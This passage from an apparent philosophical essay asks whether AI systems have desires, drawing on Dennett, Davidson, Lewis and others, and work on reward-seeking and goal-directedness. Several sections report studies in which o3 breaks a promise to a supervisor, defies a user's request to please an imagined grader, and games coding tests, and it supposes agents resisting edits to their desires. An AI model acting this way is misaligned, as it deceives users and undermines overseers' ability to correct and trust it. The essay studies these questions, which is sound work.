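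A model can reason about a grader without caring what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

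gap = R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions)

where R is how often the copy writes comprehensions. If the copies did so 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The users matter because a model that read only about the grader might assume that users had the same taste, and write comprehensions to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of the same o3 training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less. They then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward finishing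 the task and leaders want honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the opposite. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

These results come from a single training run of an old model, and the invented documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than it had before reading either, perhaps because they brought honesty to mind. But that would not explain why the gap widened during training. Training other models to cheat on programming tests also widened the gap. On short coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

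None of this meets Turner's conditions. When the model breaks its promise, it also completes the task, so it has not chosen reward over the task. Some other tests do offer that choice. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but a stray piece of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 answered 4. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, o3's final action was aimed at the grader in about 40% of cases, well short of 70%. Satisfying the grader in these examples also did not require tampering with any signal.

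Wanting a grader's approval also differs from wanting a reward signal, since no signal arrives during tests like these. The model pursues the approval of a grader it has imagined or read about, and such approval accompanied reward in training, much as juice did for the baby. The mechanism Turner described in 2022 would produce this behavior in a network that thought about graders during training. If that is what happened, Turner was right about how reward works but too confident about what it would lead models to care about.

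A model might also want approval only as a means, for instance to avoid having its aims changed by further training. The definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately covers both this case and wanting approval for its own sake. Asking the model does not help much in telling the two apart. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that almost any mention of reward set off long reasoning about what "they" would want the model to think they wanted, and that this reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

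Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 directed much of their effort at the system that scored them.

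### An agent whose desires something else edits

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) explains how a planner could learn from reward without aiming at it. Byrnes imagines an agent called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a "demon" who can change what she desires. The demon compares her desire for a situation with the reward signal that accompanies it. Suppose her desire for a party is 10 and the signal is −5. The demon does not understand parties, so it makes whatever she is thinking about at the time a little less desirable. In reinforcement learning terms, her desires are predicted rewards and the demon is the process that corrects them after an error.

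Together, DEDRA and the demon tend towards high reward. But DEDRA does the planning, and she plans for what she desires. She will desire the reward signal only if she happened to be thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrived. Byrnes thinks this could give her a weak drive for reward, one wish among many, like most people's wish to feel good. A strong drive, in which she cared about nothing else, seems less likely.

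One of Byrnes's reasons, which also explains blocking in rats, is that the first idea to predict a reward tends to keep the credit for it. Suppose a child learns early on that sweets predict a certain reward, and years later learns that some signal in her brain predicts it equally well. By then the sweets already predict the reward correctly, so there is no prediction error to make the brain signal desirable.

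For language models, this argument may support the opposite conclusion. A model already has a concept of a grader before its training by reward begins, and "the grader will accept this" predicts reward in thousands of tasks that otherwise have little in common. Training could easily reinforce that idea first.

Byrnes also asks how DEDRA would feel about the demon. People do not usually mind if their taste in ice cream changes, but a mother would mind a lot if her brain gradually made her stop loving her children. An agent that understood its situation might therefore try to stop the editing, unless the editing had made it approve of being edited. Developers could instead limit how far the reward signal can change an agent's desires. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) concludes that this can help with specification gaming but makes other problems worse, because more would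 then depend on the order in which the agent learned things and how it extended its early desires to new situations.

### Reward as evidence

In the standard theory, reward is both the signal a learner learns from and the quantity an ideal learner maximises. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that nothing in people can play both roles. If reward is the innate signal set off by food, sex or injury, it suits the first role. But then science and love are only ways of getting more of the signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, it suits the second role, but a person has to acquire such goals somehow. If she learns them, her learning must have had some other aim before she had them.

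De Font-Reaulx's solution is that the mind tries to obtain "basic value" and uses reward signals as evidence to estimate it. Similarly, a person uses the image on her retina to judge how far away a tree is, but her judgement is about the tree, not the image. Other evidence can change the estimate of basic value too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before any new reward signal has arrived.

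The mathematics needs only a small change. A hidden parameter θ now determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of doing a in the state s and ending up in s′. The learner never observes this quantity. It receives a signal o and uses it in the ordinary prediction error in place of the reward. In simple cases, its predictions still become correct in the long run as long as the signal is right on average:

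E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

If basic value lay in healthy eating and the signal responded to sugar, the predictions would settle in the wrong place.

On this view, an agent that understood its own reward signal would not wirehead, because stimulating the signal would no more produce what it represents than painting a nearer tree on one's glasses would bring the tree closer. But this holds only for an agent that treats the signal as evidence of something else, and nothing in REINFORCE ensures that a network will. It is also unclear what could make healthy eating, rather than sugar, the thing that someone's mind estimates. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation and compares it to holiness, which a man, Kurt, might pursue even if nothing is holy. This explains Kurt's behaviour, but it doesn't identify anything that his reward signals could represent correctly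 or incorrectly.

### Which human values should an AI learn?

The difference between desire and reward also affects what an AI system should learn about people. One approach to alignment is to build systems that learn what humans value and promote it. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several ways: they have desires, preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, reward functions. Butlin takes a person's reward function to be an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purposes of learning. It probably includes food, injury and some kinds of company. People have to learn to value books, ice cream and particular friends, so these are not part of it.

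The reward function has an advantage over desires as a target because it is more basic. A person's desires depend on what she happened to come across, so she would have had different ones if she had grown up elsewhere. Butlin proposes judging any target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. A life high in reward would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include real friends, if the rewards of company require them. Psychologists have suggested that making progress in learning is rewarding, in which case the life would include some knowledge and skill.

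Butlin gives several reasons for doubt. If the brain generates the reward signal internally, stimulating the brain directly could give a life a very high score, but few people would call that life good. If pleasure is the reward, a life spent in a machine that simulated wonderful experiences would score highly too. People may also not have a single reward function to learn, because the brain seems to use several systems to learn what is valuable, and these may differ in what they treat as a reward. De Font-Reaulx's proposal would add another doubt, since a system that maximised someone's reward signals would maximise the evidence that her life was going well rather than how well it went.

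Desires avoid some of these problems. A woman who wants her oldest friend to recover from an illness does not want a simulation of the recovery, or the feeling of having heard good news. Her reward function, as Butlin describes it, contains nothing about this friend. An AI system that served only her reward function could do equally well by finding her another friend.

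## Can a desire be a pattern that an interpreter finds in behaviour?

Interpretationists think that someone has a desire if ascribing it to her is part of the best overall interpretation of her behaviour. They take their clue from how we learn about desires. Her friends, or an AI system meant to serve her desires, have to work out what she wants mostly from what she says and does. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts this view with realism. A realist treats having a belief as like having a virus, which is a fact about a person's insides that outsiders can only guess at, while an interpretationist treats it as more like having style. Dennett wanted a position in between, on which beliefs and desires are objective but can be seen only by someone who looks for them in the right way.

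### One chess player, three stances

Dennett's clearest example uses the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each either on or off. Everything that happens in it follows from one rule. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next step. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, and in every other case it will be off. Dennett explains in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess against itself.

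Someone who takes the physical stance towards this grid applies the rule to every cell. The predictions are always right, but they require following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

The design stance relies on what the parts do. A glider is a five-cell shape that travels diagonally across the grid, and an eater is a shape that destroys gliders and then repairs itself. An observer who knows how streams of gliders encode the computer's symbols can ignore individual cells and follow the chess program. Predicting this way is much quicker, but it will fail if stray debris breaks one of the parts.

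From the intentional stance, the observer ignores the program as well. She assumes that the configuration wants checkmate and knows where the pieces are, works out the best move, and predicts the gliders that stand for that move. She will be wrong whenever the program plays badly, but this method saves her an enormous amount of work. It does the same when we predict people. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if a brick flies at him, but nobody could do it by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from there to his muscles.

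### Patterns that are really there

Dennett holds that the desire for checkmate can be a real pattern in behaviour, not just an observer's way of talking. Using an idea from the theory of data compression, he counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. A picture made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety, takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If every row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, a much shorter description will do. If a few dots are the wrong colour, the description must list them as exceptions, but it can still be shorter than 900 bits. If too many dots are wrong, listing the exceptions uses up the whole saving, and the pattern is no longer there.

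By this test, the chess player's desire is real, because ascribing it lets an observer describe what the grid will do far more briefly than by listing cells, even after allowing for blunders. Astrologers also believe they have found patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them.

Dennett argues that desires are more than a convenience for observers who can't do the physics, and he illustrates this with a story about Martians who can. A woman on the phone asks her husband to pick up some wine on his way home. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive and a man will get out with a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction by calculating the paths of countless particles, but will find the human's success miraculous. The Martian has missed that the wine would probably have arrived even if the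 usual road had been closed. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes, Dennett says that patterns of belief and desire persist despite physical disturbances like this one.

Some readers took Dennett to mean that such patterns cannot cause anything. He answered with the example of a sign saying "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by would affect the crowd more than changing the sign's colour or lettering, so we should look for the cause in the beliefs the sign produces. A realist can agree and add that if those beliefs are causes, they must be something in the passers-by.

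### Davidson and the principle of charity

Davidson, who held that a desire and a belief together cause an action, also asked how anyone could discover another person's beliefs and desires from scratch. Suppose a linguist meets a woman whose language no outsider knows, and she says the same sentence whenever it rains. The linguist can conclude that the sentence means "it is raining" only by assuming that she believes it is raining. But to find out what she believes, the linguist needs to know what her sentences mean.

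Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own standards, and looks for the interpretation that best fits this assumption. Davidson thought charity was necessary because if an interpretation made a speaker wrong about almost everything, we would have no reason to think it had identified her beliefs. He later extended the method to desires using Jeffrey's decision theory. The interpreter starts with which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, and from these preferences works out her probabilities, her utilities and the meanings of her words together.

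Dennett's intentional stance also assumes that the system is rational. But Davidson thought that only a creature with a language could have beliefs and desires, while Dennett ascribed them to animals and chess computers.

### Lewis and the inner cause

Lewis also began with what everyone knows about how someone with beliefs and desires behaves, but he read this common knowledge as a description of inner causes. In a 1972 paper, he compared it to a detective's account of how X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder. The detective defines X, Y and Z by what each of them did, so the butler is X if he did what the detective says X did, and there was no X if nobody did anything of the sort.

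On this functionalist view, Nora's desire for tea is whatever state inside her has the right causes and effects. Thirst or the smell of tea tends to produce it, and together with a belief about where the tea is, it tends to send her there. In people the state is presumably in the brain, while in a Martian it might be hydraulic. Jerry Fodor also required sentence-like structures in the brain. For Lewis, any kind of state can fill the role, but if nothing in Nora came close to filling it, she would not want tea, however well we could predict her behaviour by assuming that she did.

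### Thermostats and lookup tables

If a system has a desire whenever attributing one helps predict its behaviour, a thermostat seems to have desires. We can explain why it closes a switch by saying that it "perceives" that the room is below 65°F, "wants" it to be at 65, and "thinks" that closing the switch will help. Dennett accepted the thermostat as the simplest case on a scale with no sharp boundary.

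Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a unity condition that would exclude the thermostat. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just these behaviours. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. All of the thermostat's switching already has the same mechanical explanation, so a desire isn't needed to unite it. The same condition separates the noise-maker from a Radioman who only reaches for knobs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, however, questions whether anyone could sort agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

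Ned Block objected by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. A chess version would store a grandmaster's answer to every sequence of moves. We could use the intentional stance to predict this machine as well as we predict the grandmaster, although the machine only looks up stored moves.

Dennett generally held that the inner design does not matter. In his example, described in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, Ruth has a copy of Mary's design and Sally has a different design that produces the same behaviour, but all three are the same intentional system. Like Sally, the table could produce the same behaviour from a different design, but nobody could build it. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a table that covers 20 of the opponent's turns needs 30²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A real machine that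 plays well must produce its moves from something far smaller than the table, which presumably represents the position and compares possible moves.

This reply explains why good play is strong evidence of a suitable inner structure, but it does not show that the structure is irrelevant. If anything, it suggests that the structure matters. On Lewis's view, the table has no desires, because no state in it combines with different beliefs to produce different moves. The table is like the program that stored a separate answer for every pair of drinks.

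### Leaving the umbrella at home

Clara leaves her umbrella at home. She may want to stay dry and believe that it will not rain, or want to get wet and believe that it will. If she later shelters under an awning during a shower, the second interpretation works only if she also has a strange belief, perhaps that it is wetter under the awning. An interpreter could keep adding such beliefs, but Davidson's principle of charity counts against doing so because it attributes more and more false beliefs to Clara.

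More than one interpretation might still fit the behaviour. This did not worry Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and having two scales does not make temperature any less real.

Dennett thought this comparison made the problem look too small. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree and are equally reliable in the long run, but they sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown expects Ella to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his wrong prediction as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about what Ella believes and wants.

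This is hard to accept about something so serious. Dennett granted that someone who looked closely enough at what was happening in Ella would have predicted her death, but pointed out that looking this closely means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. A functionalist would ask why an interpreter who wants to know what Ella wanted should not do that.

### Planners and rewards

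In Clara's case, the interpreter can exchange one desire for another by changing her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that changing how rational she is works too. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, mistakes included. The resulting behaviour is the agent's policy, π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

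p(R) = π

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function. Watching the agent for longer would not help identify its reward function, because this is true even for an observer who already knows the entire policy.

Suppose Clara takes her umbrella on grey mornings, unless she is late, and leaves it at home on clear ones. Each row of this table would lead to exactly that behaviour. The last column shows what a helpful assistant would do if it believed that row.

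| Planner | Reward | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best action, but forgets things when late | Staying dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly | Remind her when she is late |
| Does what the planner above would do for the opposite reward | The opposite of the reward above | Hide the umbrella on grey mornings |
| Does what Clara does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
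| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Clara does in that situation, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
| Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Clara does in that situation, 0 for anything else | Get her to do something else |

Choosing the simplest row would favour the absurd rows at the bottom, and it would not distinguish what Clara wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For the bottom three rows, that program needs little more than a description of what Clara does, plus a line or two of code. For the top row, it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. The second row is about as complex as the top row, because it just reverses the sign of the planner and the reward.

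Two steps in this argument are uncertain. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue this partly on the grounds that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study of Allais's choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even a complete description of people's behaviour would not settle who was right.

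People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Examples include the principle of charity and the idea that being late makes people forgetful. Davidson would have accepted this conclusion, because he never supposed that behaviour could be interpreted without assumptions. It is more troubling for anyone interpreting an AI system. Assumptions about which actions are mistakes work among people partly because people are alike, and a machine may make quite different mistakes.

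### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a given utility function predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. The earlier example of the mouse and the cheese used the paper's definition.

The first step is to decide what pursuing a utility function looks like, given that an agent may do it badly. For every level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision, the probability of action d in situation s is then

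π_β(d | s) = exp(β u(s, d)) / Σ exp(β u(s, d′))

where u(s, d) is the expected utility of the action and the sum covers all available actions. The number β (beta) measures competence. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. If there are n actions,

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here E is the average over what the system actually does, and max_β means that we use whichever β predicts best.

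Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which predicts exactly that rate. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

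| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the highest possible score for pursuing it, because a negative β describes an agent that wants cheese and reliably does the wrong thing. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This assumes that agents tend to get what they want, which seems sensible but is a normative assumption, not something learned from the mouse.

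In one experiment, they computed MEG for agents that behaved perfectly in a small grid, and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent did so on purpose. The score stayed high when the algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the one it was optimising.

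MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The score depends on which variables the researcher measures, so a low score may just mean that nobody measured the right ones. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative, since any behaviour maximises some utility function over the system's own actions. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings. Computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

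Rajcic and Søgaard add that a mouse looking for cheese in a maze without any would score 0, the same as a mouse that wandered about. This resembles the case of Janet, who wants a mango but isn't doing anything to get one, and it has a similar remedy, which is to put cheese in the maze and see what each mouse does. Their example of two mice that react to each other is harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

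MEG also gives a low score to a mouse that is trying hard but has a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. An agent that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if its performance is imperfect. For example, the abilities needed to build towers of a certain height include measuring blocks accurately. The method works only where researchers can identify such abilities and test them separately.

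### What inner representations add

A realist about inner representations has a more direct way to choose between the interpretations of Clara. If a state in her brain tracks the weather and currently represents a dry day, she did not leave her umbrella at home in the hope of getting wet. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try something similar with a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. They recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were from the model's internal activity, and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. A wrong move can then be evidence of a mistaken belief rather than a different goal.

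Looking for goals inside a system is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals, because very different weights can serve the same goal. But this result only shows that raw weights are a bad place to look, and Arghal and colleagues looked at activity instead. A better objection is that a system may have a goal without representing it. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow. Nothing in its head would represent cheese, though we might still best describe the mouse as seeking cheese.

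*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test that lies between the two approaches. The test is whether the system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, rather than whether the intentional stance improves our predictions. The system's inner states therefore matter, but none of them has to look like a sentence or a map.

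Realism also has to add a requirement that a system's goals be coherent to some extent. Interpretation includes this requirement automatically, as Shea points out in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, an April 2026 summary of a paper on AI agency. If a system saved money and gave it away in no particular order, attributing either goal to it wouldn't help us predict what it would do. A realist says that a system has a goal if an inner state represents an outcome and the system uses that state to choose its actions. A system could have many such states and still undo with one action what it had achieved with another.

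Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both food and her friends' good opinion. She will do badly at both unless she weighs them against each other fairly consistently from moment to moment. Shea argues that realists should therefore count mechanisms for coherence as part of what makes something an agent, alongside the mechanisms that represent goals and work out how to achieve them. More sophisticated systems have a greater need for coherence because their actions can conflict in more ways. Engineers who want to build agents will have to supply this coherence through architecture or training.

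Shea's requirement applies to agents, and he treats it as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. Treating it as a strict condition on having desires would be a mistake. The child whose juice-shard has more influence on behaviour when a pouch is in view does not weigh juice against play consistently, but it would be odd to deny that the child wants juice.

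## Do language models and language agents have desires?

A coin-sorting machine separates pennies from pounds without wanting to, and a language model might likewise produce text without wanting to. Philosophers have therefore asked whether language models are agents before asking what they want.

### Which learners are agents?

Dretske's account suggests testing whether learning gave some inner state control over the system's behaviour because of what that state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that this test is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by guessing, receiving the correct label and adjusting its weights. Some pattern of activity in the network came to indicate pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because it indicated pandas. AlexNet therefore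 passes Dretske's test, but it has only a function, as a heart does, and not a goal, since it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the learner is always given the correct answer and its output doesn't affect which example comes next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement, was not given correct answers, and each of its moves changed the next screen. It estimated Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrected the estimate by temporal-difference learning. For example, one door in a game might give 2 points and end the game, while another leads to an empty room where the next move earns 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate for the second door settles at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so DQN chooses that door even though going through it earns no immediate points.

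Butlin argues that reinforcement learners have a minimal kind of agency because they are sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that they produce outputs because of what those outputs make possible later. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons.

Pretraining a language model is more like training AlexNet, because the model's guesses cannot change the text it sees next. When someone uses the trained model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but pretraining never reinforced tokens for their later effects.

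Butlin returned to language models in "The agency in language agents" (2024). The abstract on PhilPeople gives the reason for doubt, which is that language agents select their outputs by querying a language model. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises Butlin's verdicts on four kinds of system:

| System | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
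| Chatbot without further training | Borderline | It depends on how systematically the model learns within a conversation |
| Chatbot trained by reinforcement on human ratings | Yes, with a reservation | Training favours tokens that improve the whole answer, but not answers that improve the later conversation |
| Language agent with memory, reflection and a list of goals | Yes | It can learn which actions serve its goals |
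| Reflexion, an agent that evaluates its own attempts | Clearly yes | Its designers built it to collect and use this kind of information |

The reservation about chatbots applies less to newer models. For example, OpenAI's o3 increasingly searched its environment for a grader during reinforcement learning, so its training must have included tasks with several steps.

### The party in Smallville

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some language agents have desires too. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town. Each resident consists of a language model, GPT-3.5, and a program that stores the resident's observations and goals as English sentences. The program picks out important memories, prompts the model to plan the resident's day, and carries out the plan. One resident, Isabella, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited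 the whole town, asked people what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, most leading theories imply that Isabella wanted the party. She was disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true, which satisfies an action-based theory. An interpretationist would attribute the desire to her because little else unites all her conversations that day. Fodor's theory requires inner states that have meaning and cause behaviour, and the sentences in her files do both. The designers also made these sentences work the way people ordinarily think beliefs and desires work, as Lewis's functionalism requires. Her attention fits too, because Smallville's residents consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new.

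On a pleasure-based theory, Isabella has no desires if pleasure requires consciousness and she isn't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do their duty without taking pleasure in it. But they concede that Isabella may have no desires if scientists define desire by its role in human psychology specifically, since she works so differently from a human.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The action-based and interpretationist verdicts rest on the same facts about Isabella's behaviour, so they hardly count as two separate pieces of evidence. The survey also omits the reward theories, whose conditions are harder for a language agent to meet.

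Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a further condition for having desires, beyond behaving like this. A marionette could move just like a person, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement would explain it. They suggest that nothing whose behaviour is explained in this way has a mind of its own. The condition excludes the hero of a novel, even if the author works out everything the hero does from the hero's beliefs and wishes. It also excludes companies, because when Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer files the papers with the thought that Microsoft is suing. Isabella meets the condition, since no engineer thought about which neighbour she would invite first.

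But the language model might control Isabella as a novelist controls a character. The program prompts the model for what Isabella would do next, and if the model has beliefs about this, they explain everything she does, just as the novelist's beliefs explain the character's actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a language model on its own has no mind, and they do doubt that its desires are stable enough to make it an agent. But then their case for Isabella would get weaker as the evidence for beliefs in language models got stronger. In a more recent paper, also on PhilPeople, Butlin and others consider what would have the mind. The candidates include a single running instance of the model and a persona, which might belong to one instance or to the model as a whole.

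### Is a stored goal a desire?

Butlin accepts that Isabella is an agent and that she represents her goal. In this respect she is closer to having desires than DQN, whose goal is only implicit in its reward signal. But Radioman also has a state that combines with his beliefs to make him turn on radios, and Butlin agrees with Quinn that something is missing in his case. According to the Sorbonne Université slides, Butlin places two further conditions on desire.

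One condition is that the agent uses the goal in practical reasoning. The process that selects its actions must be one that succeeds or fails according to how well those actions serve the goal. It is unclear whether Isabella meets this condition, because the model behind her first learned to predict text. Suppose her description said she was forgetful. A good prediction might be that she forgets to invite anyone, while good practical reasoning would have her write a list. If the model is only predicting, it portrays a woman who wants a party, but nothing in the system is trying to make the party happen.

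We shouldn't infer from a model's pretraining that all it does is predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the training that follows pretraining, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Butlin also leaves open whether models have acquired practical reasoning as a further function. I think recent coding agents probably have, though the case is much weaker for GPT-3.5. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks strengthens whatever makes a coding agent's code pass its tests, so it selects outputs by how well they serve the goal stated in the task.

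Butlin's other condition concerns where desires come from. In people, the same reward signals shape many desires, so the desires tend to fit together. Frustration leads people to revise desires that conflict. People's activities also strengthen some desires and let others fade, and people endorse some and repress others when they reflect on them. A designer typed in Isabella's goal, and although she reflects on her memories, doing so never changes the goal.

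This may be how human desires typically develop without being necessary for desire. If a woman woke from an operation with a new craving for pickles, she would want pickles before she had any chance to fit the craving in with the rest of her life. Butlin argued in a 2017 paper that hunger is not a desire, so he might call the craving a drive. But a craving for pickles in particular seems more like a desire than like hunger.

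The condition might also be easy to meet. An engineer could add a few lines of code that prompt the model every evening to identify which of Isabella's goals conflict, then delete the less important ones. Butlin would have to either accept that this gives her desires or explain what makes the human processes different. Still, coherence matters to agency, and Shea (2026) notes in *Representation and Agency* that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked it.

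Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss cases like Radioman. They consider Chris Heathwood's view that satisfying a desire makes a life go better only if the desire is a genuine attraction and not a mere disposition to act. One way to draw this distinction is to say that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it reached the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. Isabella would then be genuinely attracted to inviting people but not to the party itself, which she did not reason her way to. Radioman's problem was also with his basic aim, not his choice of means. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* also raises the possibility that genuine desires require conscious experience and other desires do not.

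Part of the dispute may come from different uses of the word "desire". If Carruthers is right to separate goals from affective desires, Isabella could have the goal of holding a party without feeling anything like excitement about it.

### Do models have stable dispositions to act?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models themselves have inner states that represent the world. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Using probes, the researchers could then tell from the model's internal activity whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7%. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have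 them.

Some of the evidence that language models have desires comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after playing the responder. This is weak evidence of planning, because earlier text can influence a model that has no plan. Coding agents are a better example of planning. They break a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails.

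Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about attributing desires even to these agents. Their goals come from a user's prompt, they begin each session without memories, and their training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt, with no clear hierarchy of goals. The first reason does not seem very strong, since an employee can want to finish a job her manager gave her. Agents also sometimes adopt goals that no user gave them, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. The second reason does not apply to agents that keep their memories in files, as Smallville's residents do.

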